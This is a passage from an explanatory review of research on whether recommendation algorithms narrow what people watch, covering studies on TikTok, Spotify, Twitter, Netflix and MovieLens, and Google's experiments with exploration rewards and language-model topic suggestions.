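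The studies also differ on who is most at risk. Wang and colleagues found that women and people in China's largest cities were more prone to cocoons, whereas Sukiennik and colleagues found less variety among men and people in smaller cities. On Kuaishou, age, gender, city and phone price together explained only about 1% of the differences between people. All three studies found somewhat more narrowing among younger users.

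Piao and colleagues (2023) attribute cocoons to the way people and algorithms adapt to each other. According to a summary by Tsinghua University, users gradually lose access to all but a few topics as they keep interacting with the algorithm. They can widen their feeds again by rejecting videos they would usually accept and by exploring at random. This fits the models in which a greedy system can get stuck unless the platform or the viewer supplies evidence about other topics.

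### Half a year of TikTok

For *Counting How the Seconds Count*, presented in 2026, researchers collected the TikTok histories of 100 people and analysed 2.65 million videos. An AI model converted each video's images and sound into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to sort the videos into 100 clusters, such as pets or cooking while talking to the camera. To check the clusters, they asked 22 people which of two sets of videos came from a single cluster. The participants chose correctly 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

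On an average day, TikTok showed each person videos from about 52 clusters, but the person spent half of their viewing time on five. Over six months, a person's top five clusters took up only 22% of the time. About four of the top five changed from one day to the next. Some of this turnover must be chance, since a single long video can push one cluster ahead of another. A feed that looks narrow on one day may be fairly broad over several months, and an audit of only a day or two can miss this.

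The share of viewing time people spent on their top clusters did not grow over 160 days. This is better evidence on whether feeds keep narrowing than the Chinese records, because the researchers grouped videos by their actual content and measured shares of viewing time, which depend less on how much people watch.

However, it does not rule out early narrowing. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* notes that TikTok generally supplies only the last 180 days of an account's history. The records of long-standing users therefore begin after their feeds have adapted. The donors were also young, with 96% under 35.

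An average that stays flat can also hide people moving in opposite directions. *Evaluating Cognitive-Behavioral Fixation via Multimodal User Viewing Patterns on Social Media* (2025) presents three example users. Two concentrated on fewer topics over time, and the third hardly changed. One of the first two ended up watching mainly cooking and politics. Three users are too few to show how common each pattern is.

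The TikTok researchers also found that people saw less popular videos over time, with the average number of likes falling by about 617 per day. They take this as a sign that recommendations became more individual. But they looked up the like counts afterwards, so the videos people watched first had up to five months longer to collect likes.

### Do people with wider tastes stay longer?

The largest study of variety and loyalty covers music. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used a map of songs that Spotify had built from more than 850 million playlists. Each song has a position given by 40 numbers, and songs that often share a playlist are close together. For each listener, the researchers calculated the average position of all the songs played, μ, and then a score:

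GS = Σ w_j cos(s_j, μ) / Σ w_j

Here s_j is the position of song j, w_j is how often the listener played it, and cos is 1 for two positions in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. A listener who plays only one song scores 1. One who plays two unrelated songs equally often scores 0.71, and one who plays the first song nine times for every play of the second scores 0.91. A high score marks a "specialist" and a low score a "generalist". Unlike a count of songs, the score treats two Beatles songs as less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

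For the vast majority of paying subscribers, the music they chose themselves was more varied than what Anderson and colleagues call programmed listening. This included radio stations generated from a song, charts and playlists compiled by editors, and personalised playlists. Many of these are meant to keep to one style. The researchers also note that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want to explore.

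To study loyalty, the researchers measured variety in July 2018 and checked what people had done a year later. The table shows differences from the average rate for all users, in percentage points.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Left Spotify, least active subscribers | +30 | +5 |
| Left Spotify, highly active subscribers | +3 | −7 |
| Began paying, most active free users | +3 | +38 |

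These differences between people who played similar numbers of songs are large, but they don't show that broader recommendations would persuade specialists to stay. Someone who loves music may both explore widely and pay for a subscription for years. Someone who uses Spotify only at the gym, and another service for everything else, would look like a specialist and could easily cancel. Comparing people who play equal numbers of songs doesn't rule out either explanation. Anderson and colleagues say the link may not be causal. The later Spotify podcast experiment avoided part of this problem by assigning recommendations at random.

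Listeners' scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and a year later. Those who broadened their listening did so mainly by playing more from their own collections and less programmed music. But this part of the study ranked each person against others who were equally active. If every subscriber's taste had narrowed by the same amount, nobody's rank would have changed, so the stable scores don't show that people's listening stayed as varied as before.

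Recommendations may also affect different people differently. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of online music, argues that researchers should distinguish users by how they rely on recommendations. A randomised test by Anderson and colleagues gives this some support, since ranking by relevance mattered much more for specialists than for generalists.

When people leave a service, the average across its viewers can change even if nobody's habits do. Suppose 50 viewers each watch ten subjects and 50 others each watch four, so that the average is seven. Over the year, ten of the broad viewers and 30 of the narrow ones leave. The remaining 60 watch eight subjects on average, so the audience seems to have broadened. If a repetitive feed drives people away, the records will tend to understate the problem, because the people it harmed most have stopped producing data. Grouping people by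 how long they stayed, as Li and colleagues did on Kuaishou, prevents the false trend but does not show why the others left.

### Learning from a few survey answers

Loyalty is at best an indirect sign of satisfaction, so platforms also survey some viewers about individual videos and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. YouTube does this with star ratings.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that a large short-video platform uses for ranking, along with earlier methods of using questionnaire answers. One has the ranking model predict the questionnaire answer alongside its other outputs. Another fills in missing answers and tries to correct for how few people respond and which people do. A third uses the answers directly to train a ranking model on which video should come first.

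The correction matters because satisfied viewers may be more willing to respond. In an invented example, a platform shows a survey question to 600 fans, 90% of whom are satisfied, and 400 bored viewers, 40% of whom are satisfied. If 10% of the fans respond but only 5% of the bored viewers do, the platform receives 80 answers, 62 of them positive, and estimates satisfaction at 78%, when the true figure is 70%. Counting each fan's answer ten times and each bored viewer's answer 20 times gives the right result if the platform knows the response rates and respondents are typical of their group, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who have already left the platform.

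Surveys that ask about one video at a time also fail to detect satiation. A viewer might give each of ten chess videos a high rating and still find the ten together tedious. A model trained on those ratings would recommend more chess. To detect satiation, a platform would have to ask about a whole session or the feed in general.

The TikTok study did collect ratings of whole sessions. Participants browsed their own feeds on a computer for ten minutes and then rated the quality of the videos from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the mix of topics in each session with the mix in the person's history. Sessions whose mix differed more from the history got slightly higher ratings (p = 0.02).

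This could mean that people welcome a change, but the comparison is flawed because the number of videos in a session affects how unusual it looks. A session contained only about 20 to 30 videos, and so few videos rarely match a long history spread over 100 clusters. People who enjoyed a session may have watched more of each video and so seen fewer in ten minutes. That would make enjoyable sessions look more unusual even if the viewers had no preference for novelty.

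In the same study, however, a liked video tended to resemble the ten videos before it more than the ten after it. People may start to like a subject more after seeing several videos about it, which is the opposite of satiation, at least within a sitting. Alternatively, TikTok may switch to other subjects after a like.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how well ranking by engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted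 to see similar tweets.

On average, people valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological list's, by 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a random tweet from the algorithm's list above one from the chronological list about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time if both tweets were political. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

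Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based list. The extra time therefore came with only a small gain in what people said they valued, and with a loss for political material. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive viewing allows for such a gap, but a survey at one moment cannot show whether impulse caused it.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan material, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore narrow the range of views they see. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and people might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

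These figures don't transfer directly to video. Twitter users could choose a chronological list of tweets from accounts they followed, but a feed like TikTok's consists mostly of recommendations and has no equivalent list to compare it with. The clearest mismatch involved political tweets. That is a reason to check news and commentary on video platforms, but we can infer little from it about cookery or chess. Milli and colleagues did not measure the range of subjects in either list, so their results do not show whether Twitter relied too heavily on recent behaviour.

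## Controlled experiments with viewers

Viewing records cannot show whether recommendations narrow what people watch or whether people with narrow tastes use recommendations differently. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people different recommendation lists and comparing what they choose. Most such experiments are small or last only a few days, and one of the largest used podcasts rather than video.

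### Personalised and popular podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019 as part of a product rollout. The participants were 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For about half of the users, a neural network picked the ten by predicting which podcasts each person would follow, based on their music history and demographic details. The other half saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

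| | Popular list | Personalised list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played any podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36% |
| Podcast plays per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +29% |
| Entropy across 13 categories, per listener | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6% |
| Gini coefficient of follows, top 200 podcasts | 0.588 | 0.450 | −23% |

The fourth row shows how far each listener's mix of categories lies from the average mix. Personalisation therefore increased listening and made each listener's choices less varied, but it made listeners less alike and spread their follows more evenly over the catalogue. Few experiments measure both engagement and the variety of people's choices in the same randomly assigned users. Pinterest's live tests, for example, counted the interests that people saw in the feed, not the ones they picked.

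Spotify's personalised podcast list raised engagement and lowered variety, but mostly in different people. Holtz and colleagues used age, gender and account age to estimate the list's effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever list they saw. With the personalised list, these people played slightly fewer podcasts (0.08 fewer on average), and their entropy, a measure of variety, fell by about 11%. All of the extra listening came from people who would otherwise have played nothing. If non-listeners are counted as having zero variety, average entropy rose by 21%.

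The fall in variety is also hard to interpret because people listened so little. Those who played anything averaged about 1.6 plays with the popular list and 1.5 with the personalised one. With so few plays, entropy depends heavily on how many category labels each show has. One play of a parenting show with four labels gives an entropy of 1.39, while one play of a show with a single label gives 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from shows with fewer labels.

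The personalised shelf also affected other parts of the app. Plays that began outside the home page rose by 10%, compared with 56% on the home page, and their entropy was 3% lower. The recommendations may have changed what people went looking for, or people may have followed recommended shows and later opened them from their library.

After the trial, the differences between the two groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared within the 11 weeks the researchers tracked. They infer that a platform can correct any unwelcome effects of personalisation. This is encouraging, but Spotify also varied how often it showed podcasts on the home page during those weeks, and a two-week trial is a weak test of whether habits last.

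The experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, so it provides little evidence about relying too heavily on recent behaviour. The network used people's music history rather than their recent podcast plays. Spotify fixed each list in advance and removed the shelf once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the feedback loop could not operate.

### What the personalised list replaces

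Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Holtz and colleagues, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) also found that personalisation reduced individual variety, on a news site. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) studied the introduction of a recommender in online retail and found nearly the opposite, with individual variety staying level or rising and aggregate diversity falling. Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in algorithms, settings and measures (the retail study counted products and theirs counted categories).

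The effect of a recommender probably also depends on what it is compared with. A list of the ten most popular podcasts sends everyone in a group to the same ten shows, so almost any personal list would spread demand more widely. The furniture retailer Wayfair made a similar comparison, giving 95% of customers personalised recommendations and 5% popular items. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that personalisation made searches and sales more diverse across all customers. A shop that had no recommendations before has no such concentrated list to replace.

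The survey also covers a test of a "recently-viewed" recommender, which reduced the aggregate diversity of sales but did not affect individual diversity. This is some evidence that a list built on recent activity need not narrow each person's choices, though shopping differs from watching videos.

Later work at Netflix supports the Spotify result for the catalogue as a whole. Aridor, Chou and colleagues studied 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025 for *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the trial. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

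Their explanation is that a recommender defaults to hits when it can't predict well what someone wants. Suppose a subscriber would most enjoy a moderately popular Danish drama, but the system can't identify it from the limited data available. It recommends a worldwide hit, and the subscriber watches nothing. A better model identifies the drama from the same data. Very obscure titles gain little from a better model because they generate too little data and few people would rank them first.

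*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a model of Netflix viewing, checked with a randomised experiment, to estimate the effect of replacing the current recommendation system. Recommending only popular titles would cut engagement by 12% and greatly reduce the diversity of consumption. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. If that estimate is right, showing people unfamiliar titles without regard to their tastes does little to broaden what they watch.

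Neither result settles the more disputed half of the Spotify finding. Aridor and colleagues measured how viewing was spread across titles, not how varied each subscriber's viewing was.

### More of the same beside a short video

The most direct controlled test with short videos had only 30 participants, all university students. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) built an open-source platform for video experiments and demonstrated it with these students, who used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The platform resembled TikTok, except that students clicked on the next video instead of swiping to it. It had 1,000 popular short videos from five categories.

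The main feed always drew evenly from all five categories. Only the list beside each playing video changed. For two days it contained videos from the same category as the one playing, and for the other two it drew evenly from all five. Half the students started with each version.

| Median across students | Mixed list | Same-category list |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 34 seconds | 45 seconds |
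| Watch time per session | 11.7 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Runs of viewing that ended after one video | 51% | 34% |

Sessions were about 50% longer with the same-category list, mostly because students stayed longer on each video. Students went back to the main feed after 31% of videos with the mixed list and 25% with the same-category list. They left the platform at similar rates, 3.0% and 2.5%. All four differences were statistically significant.

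Students may have gone back to the feed because the mixed list disappointed them, or because they were moving between subjects as they ordinarily would. Kim and Lee report no satisfaction results that could distinguish these explanations. The longer sessions have the same ambiguity that Kleinberg and colleagues described in their model of impulsive viewing. The daily minimum also makes the per-session figures harder to interpret, since a student who has to watch for 20 minutes may do it in one long session or two short ones.

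Neither list used any information about the student beyond the video now playing. About four in five videos on the mixed list came from other categories, whether or not the student had ever shown an interest in them. The experiment therefore measures how much worse recommendations do when they ignore what someone has just chosen. The drop might have been much smaller if the list had mixed in the student's other known interests.

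Having every student try both lists reduces the effect of differences between people, but it can hide a delayed benefit. Suppose sessions last 12 minutes with either list, but two days of the mixed list give students a new interest that adds four minutes to every later session. Students who start with the mixed list then average 12 minutes with it and 16 with the same-category list. Students who start with the same-category list average 12 minutes with both. Overall, the same-category list looks better, averaging 14 minutes to the mixed list's 12, even though the mixed list produced the entire gain.

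### How many unfamiliar items people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, varied the amount of exploration directly. They asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. Participants could keep a shortlist, and a panel of five recommendations changed in response to it. Depending on the group, between none and all five were random films. The researchers used random films to find the worst harm that exploration might do, according to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*.

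People did not rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent when they included one or two random films. With more, the ratings fell significantly and people interacted much less with the panel. Microsoft describes a "fairly sharp threshold" between tolerable and intolerable amounts of exploration. Beyond it, exploration becomes less useful for gathering information, because the system learns less from people who stop clicking.

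A response of this shape makes sense when people need only one good option. In an invented example, a person sees five recommendations. Each ordinary recommendation has a 50% chance of appealing to them, and each random film has a 10% chance. With no random films, the chance that at least one of the five appeals is 97%. As random films replace the others one at a time, it falls to 94%, 90%, 82%, 67% and finally 41%. The first replacement lowers the chance by about three percentage points and the last by 26.

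A homepage of thumbnails works in much the same way, but in a feed that plays one video after another, the viewer has to sit through or skip each unwanted video. With the same chances, each random video in such a feed reduces the number of appealing videos by 0.4 on average, whether it is the first or the fifth. The finding that two exploratory items in five do little harm may therefore not hold for TikTok or Shorts.

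"No significant effect" also leaves room for a modest one. If the six groups were equal, each had about 100 people. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups if each group has

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With 100 people per group, d is 0.4 standard deviations, so a loss of half that size would usually go unnoticed. Ayiku and colleagues looked for a similar limit in logged data, without showing anyone the lists.

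### Telling people which items are exploratory

Schnabel and colleagues hid the random films among the real recommendations. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, compared this with labelling them. In a similar film-choosing task, 94 people used two interfaces in random order. One hid random films in the recommendation lists, where they made up 40% of the items. The other put the random films in a separate panel called "Random movies".

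People interacted with an average of 1.71 random films when these appeared in a labelled panel, and 0.97 when they were mixed into the ordinary recommendations without a label. Their use of the ordinary recommendations hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 4, overall satisfaction was 3.30 with the labelled panel and 3.01 without it, and people also trusted the version with the panel more. Several participants complained that the mixed recommendations looked random. One who preferred the separate panel said they sometimes wanted a film from outside their usual genre.

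An honest label may therefore encourage people to browse films they would otherwise see as bad recommendations. But the separate panel also removed the random films from the main list, so Kim's experiment can't show how much each change contributed. People were about equally happy with the film they chose with both interfaces, but Kim had excluded anyone who gave that film a low rating, which could have hidden a real difference.

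Zhao, Adomavicius and colleagues tested timing in a field experiment by rotating top recommendations out of the list once people had seen them. They found a trade-off between how accurate and how fresh the recommendations seemed.

### A broader list on a film site

These tasks took minutes, and participants chose from fictitious services. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer trial on MovieLens, the film site that Nguyen, Hui and colleagues had used to study filter bubbles.

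They began by interviewing 17 regular users. Of the 16 who answered the question, 12 had at some point felt that the site was recommending too narrow a set of films. Ten gave a clear opinion about this, and most of them did not say they wanted a wider set. Six were neutral and said that narrow or broad recommendations could be useful depending on the situation. One called the experience negative, and two others preferred broad recommendations.

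The trial covered 1,859 active users for six weeks in late 2022, with three months of follow-up. Sun and colleagues sorted the site's films into 24 groups. One set of users got a new row at the top of the homepage, with personalised recommendations drawn from all 24. Another got a similar row with a slider offering five levels of variety. A control group kept the old page but received a notice that the films might differ, so that the notice alone would not explain any difference in results.

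The clearest gains were among people whose past ratings covered a narrower range of films. They logged in 8.3 times a month with the slider and 7.0 times with the broad row, compared with 5.7 times in the control group. Only the slider's effect was clearly significant at this stage. Both groups still logged in more often than the control group after the researchers removed the new features, whereas the effects on Spotify did not outlast the trial.

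People with broader past ratings responded less favourably. With the slider, they added fewer films to their wishlists per visit (0.69 versus 1.03). Those given the broad row rated more films during the trial but added fewer to their wishlists afterwards. Perhaps they already knew how to find unfamiliar films and the new row made this harder.

Sun and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of these results are likely to be flukes. With seven measures, two types of user, two periods and three pairs of interfaces, 84 comparisons were possible. Eight passed the usual 5% threshold, and about four would be expected to pass by chance.

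The broader recommendations also had no clear effect on the variety of films that people rated. The division into broad and narrow users looks unreliable, because during the trial the "narrow" control group rated a slightly more varied set of films than the "broad" one (0.365 against 0.346 on the researchers' measure). A platform that classified people this way and adjusted their feeds accordingly might often be wrong about what they wanted.

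Few people used the slider much, and on average they adjusted it less than once each. In the survey afterwards, people were more satisfied with the ready-made broad row than with the slider. Suggestion also affected the survey answers. Among people with broad past ratings, those in the control group scored the range of films 3.5 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant broader, though they had only been told to expect something different.

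### Narrower viewing and changed opinions

Public debate about filter bubbles often assumes that a narrower feed will change what people believe. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the narrowing of the feed and the change in belief separately. They ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each next video from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four agreed with the video just watched.

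The more one-sided lists raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But most changes in political attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the few significant ones were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a feed can narrow what people watch with little or no detectable change in their opinions, and evidence about one effect does not establish whether the other occurred. The fourth experiment tested the popular "rabbit hole" idea by assigning some people increasingly extreme videos.

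The experiments also complicate the WatchLens result. In one, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer with one-sided recommendations. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with such recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the moderates leaned somewhat liberal and did not enjoy being offered more videos like one they had not chosen. Recommending similar videos may therefore shorten a session when people did not like the first video, although it lengthens the session when they did.

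Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds in the ten years of comparable experiments the team reviewed from one leading journal. The team still can't rule out that months of one-sided viewing change opinions, or that small groups of people are especially susceptible.

### What a short trial leaves out

Random assignment can show that a different list causes people to choose different things, even when they are free to ignore it. But in two of these trials, the system could not use what it had learned about a person's new interests to make better recommendations weeks later, which is how exploration is meant to help. Schnabel's participants stopped once they had picked a film, and the WatchLens lists followed the same rule on the last day as on the first.

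Sample size also limits academic experiments. Liu, Baum and colleagues noted in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, that such experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Pinterest's first TransAct model raised time spent by 2%, which the company considered worthwhile. If the standard deviation of time spent is about equal to its average, the rule of thumb above requires 40,000 people in each group to detect a 2% change and 640,000 to detect a 0.5% change. Outside researchers can rarely recruit that many people, whereas YouTube can run trials of that size on its own viewers for months.

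## Platform trials of showing viewers unfamiliar topics and channels

Several platforms have run large live trials of feeds that show more unfamiliar topics or channels. The engineers who built these feeds also wrote the papers about them, and companies have little reason to publicise failed tests, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical attempt would achieve.

### Rewarding a recommender for finding new interests

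In a 2021 study of user exploration, Chen and colleagues tried three changes to a Google recommender that serves billions of people. The recommender used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions, in this case recommendations, bring the most reward. The reward depends on how the viewer responds.

A neural network reads the viewer's history and gives each of 10 million popular items a probability, using the same kind of formula as YouTube's 2016 candidate model. But the 2016 model learned to predict the next watch, whereas this one learns to choose items with a high total reward:

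R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the recommended item, r₁ and r₂ are rewards from what the viewer does afterwards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A recommendation can therefore get credit for starting a run of enjoyable viewing, but R is zero if the viewer doesn't respond to the item itself.

One change, the entropy bonus, adds α × H to the quantity that the system is designed to maximise. H is the same entropy that researchers used to measure viewing variety on Kuaishou, but here it measures how evenly the recommender spreads its probabilities over items. A larger α pushes the recommender closer to choosing at random. The bonus is the same whether or not the viewer likes the extra items.

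Another change, the discovery reward, multiplies R by 4 when a viewer enjoys an item from a topic they haven't engaged with in the past seven days. The topics are 10,000 clusters of items that people tend to consume one after another.

Multiplying works better here than adding a fixed bonus. Suppose the reward is minutes watched. If the system added 3 for every unfamiliar item, an unfamiliar item that the viewer ignored would earn 3, more than a familiar item watched for two minutes. If the system instead multiplied the reward for unfamiliar items by 4, the ignored item would earn nothing, and an unfamiliar item watched for two minutes would earn 8.

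The last change flags each item in the viewer's history that was both enjoyable and from a new topic. Without the flag, the network may treat someone's first astronomy video as one more entry in a long list of chess videos. The flag worked mainly by reducing the influence of routine viewing. A measure of how much each item changed the network's representation of the viewer fell by 11% for ordinary items and rose by 1% for discoveries.

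Chen and colleagues first tested these changes offline, on histories they had kept out of the training data.

| | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 10 | 0.033 | 0.909 | 0.021 |
| Discovery reward | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
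| Discovery reward and flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

Accuracy measures how well the top 50 recommendations match what people went on to consume. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that belong to different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that the viewer enjoyed and whose topic did not appear in the past year of their history.

The entropy bonus at α = 0.5 and the discovery reward made recommendations about equally diverse, but the bonus reduced accuracy more and lowered serendipity. At α = 10, the list was the most varied but contained little more than half as many serendipitous items as the original, because most items a near-random recommender adds are both unfamiliar and unwelcome.

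With the seven-day window, 19% of recommendations in the training data qualified for the multiplier, compared with 12% when the window was a year. So more than a third of the recommendations counted as discoveries were of topics the viewer had engaged with in the past year but not in the past week. The method therefore rewards the system for recommending topics from earlier interests as well as new ones.

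### What happened in the live trials

The entropy bonus made recommendations more diverse in live use too, but it did not significantly improve Google's main measure of how much people enjoyed the platform. At α = 0.5, the results were slightly worse than with the original system. The discovery reward significantly improved the main measure in a six-week trial, and its advantage grew during the trial. In a two-week trial, adding the flag brought a further gain over the discovery reward alone.

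Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity explains the difference, and their offline figures offer some support. An entropy bonus of 0.1 matched the discovery reward closely on accuracy, and a bonus of 0.5 matched it on diversity, but neither raised enjoyment. Serendipity is the only measure in the table on which the discovery reward did better than both. However, the comparison covers only a few systems, which may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

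The team also tried rewarding the system for finding new channels instead of new topics. This produced more enjoyable recommendations from unfamiliar channels in offline tests, but made no difference to the main measure in the live trial. This may be because viewers don't care much whether a video on a topic they like, such as chess, comes from a channel they know.

People whose recommender was trained with the discovery reward engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and spread their activity over them more evenly. Both gaps widened during the six weeks. Chen and colleagues interpret this as people continuing to find new topics, but the widening could also come from the recommender improving as it collected more data on unfamiliar topics. The rise in topics per week is also close to what the engineers trained the system to produce, since its reward is multiplied when it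 successfully recommends a topic that has been absent for a week.

The other evidence of lasting benefit is that people came back on more days. In the flag trial, more of the casual users, who were active on one to four days in two weeks, became core users, who visit more regularly. If V is return visits, the result is fairly direct evidence that the original system over-exploited, since a version that relied less on the past week's topics did better. It is weaker evidence that people were happier with what they watched. Return visits are a form of engagement, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they continue even when the viewer barely benefits. Chen and colleagues also don't define their main measure of enjoyment or report a survey.

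The entropy bonus can also be risky when a catalogue contains many items with no past data. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation based on film ratings in which 200 of 1,000 films were new. Recommenders trained with the bonus sometimes performed far worse than the system they were meant to replace.

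### Asking a language model for the next topic

The feedback loop leaves a recommender with little evidence about how viewers respond to topics it has rarely shown them, such as astronomy for chess fans. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have learned about both subjects from text outside the platform.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, describe how Google used an LLM to find new interests for viewers on a short-video platform with billions of users. Asking an LLM to choose videos for every request would be too slow and expensive, so the engineers used it to choose topics instead. They sorted the platform's videos into 761 clusters, each with a list of keywords. Given two clusters from a viewer's history, the LLM picks a third that the viewer might like. In one example, the two clusters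 are about buses and tropical fruit, and the new one is about sharks and other sea life.

The model can work through all 579,121 possible pairs (761 × 761) in a few hours, and its answers go into a table. When a viewer opens the app, the system samples two videos from the past 30 days, favouring those the viewer responded to well, and looks up their pair of clusters in the table. The usual recommender then picks videos for that viewer, but only from the cluster listed for that pair. Two viewers with the same pair get the same new topic, though not necessarily the same videos.

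The model first needed some training on the platform's own data. The engineers collected about 250,000 cases in which someone had come to like a new cluster, then kept ten for each cluster, or 7,610 in all. When they used the same number of randomly chosen cases, the model proposed a few clusters far too often. Choosing equally from each cluster kept the new system from proposing those clusters more often just because they were already popular.

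Live tests compared the videos suggested by the LLM system with those from four kinds of recommender already in use. Two were designed to explore, one through extra training on videos from new clusters and the other by choosing clusters with an upper confidence bound rule. The other two mainly exploited known interests. The LLM system showed the largest share of videos from clusters the viewer had never interacted with. Viewers responded to its videos more favourably than to those from the exploring recommenders, and about as favourably as to those from the exploiting ones.

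The LLM system also led more people to watch videos from many different clusters in a week than the system that used the upper confidence bound rule did, at every reported threshold from 20 clusters to 200. Total watch time and the number of people who watched for at least ten minutes rose relative to a control group without the LLM. These results are better evidence than the Spotify podcast experiment that a recommender can raise variety and engagement together, although they don't show whether the same people gained on both.

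### Choosing among the model's suggestions

Some of the suggested topics had no sensible connection to the viewer's interests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, tried several ways to fix this. Adding training examples from viewing histories did not change novelty in live tests. It also risked reproducing the old feedback loop, because the model repeated its training data about 40% of the time.

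The engineers then used viewers' reactions to the suggested topics to train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. The model soon learned to repeat words that had earned high scores, such as "cat", "toys" and "BTS" (a pop group). After 5,000 training steps, the share of its answers in the correct format had dropped from over 99% to 2%.

The solution was to add a second LLM. The original model generates five times as many suggestions as the system needs, with a setting that makes them more varied. The second, trained on how viewers with the same pair of clusters responded to earlier suggestions, scores them and keeps the best. For example, if each suggestion had an independent 30% chance of appealing to a viewer, the chance that at least one of five would appeal is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The real gain would be smaller because the second model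 can't always pick the right one. Both models run before the viewer opens the app, so they don't slow the feed.

In live trials, the second model slightly reduced the share of videos from entirely new clusters, but that share stayed higher than for the other recommenders. Viewers finished more of the recommended videos and engaged with a greater number of different clusters. They responded better to the two-model system than even to the exploiting recommenders, and Google adopted it.

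The scores are based on collective reactions, mainly how often people watched a suggested topic favourably, so they favour topics that quickly appeal to many people. Selection could therefore repeat the effect of training, favouring topics such as cats over subjects that take several videos to appreciate. Variety also rose more among active viewers, possibly because they had supplied most of the feedback.

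### Moving sideways from the last video

*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for Google's short-video platform that starts from a single video. The model takes frames from the video as input and suggests a neighbouring topic, one in a different narrow cluster but the same broad cluster. For instance, a video about watercolour might lead to printmaking but not to motor racing.

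Platform records showed that people were more satisfied with videos on neighbouring topics than with more videos from the same narrow cluster. However, the system had chosen both kinds of video and may have shown neighbouring topics only when it predicted that people would like them. The live trial, which lasted over 30 days, is more convincing. It increased both the number of people who engaged for more than ten minutes a day and the number of different videos they engaged with.

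The study counted a recommendation as novel if no other model on the platform had suggested it, so its novelty result means something different from those above. The new model scored higher on this measure than the existing recommenders. A video can count as novel even if the viewer watches that subject every day. The result therefore shows that the model added different candidates, but not that viewers found new interests.

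### Summarising a longer history in words

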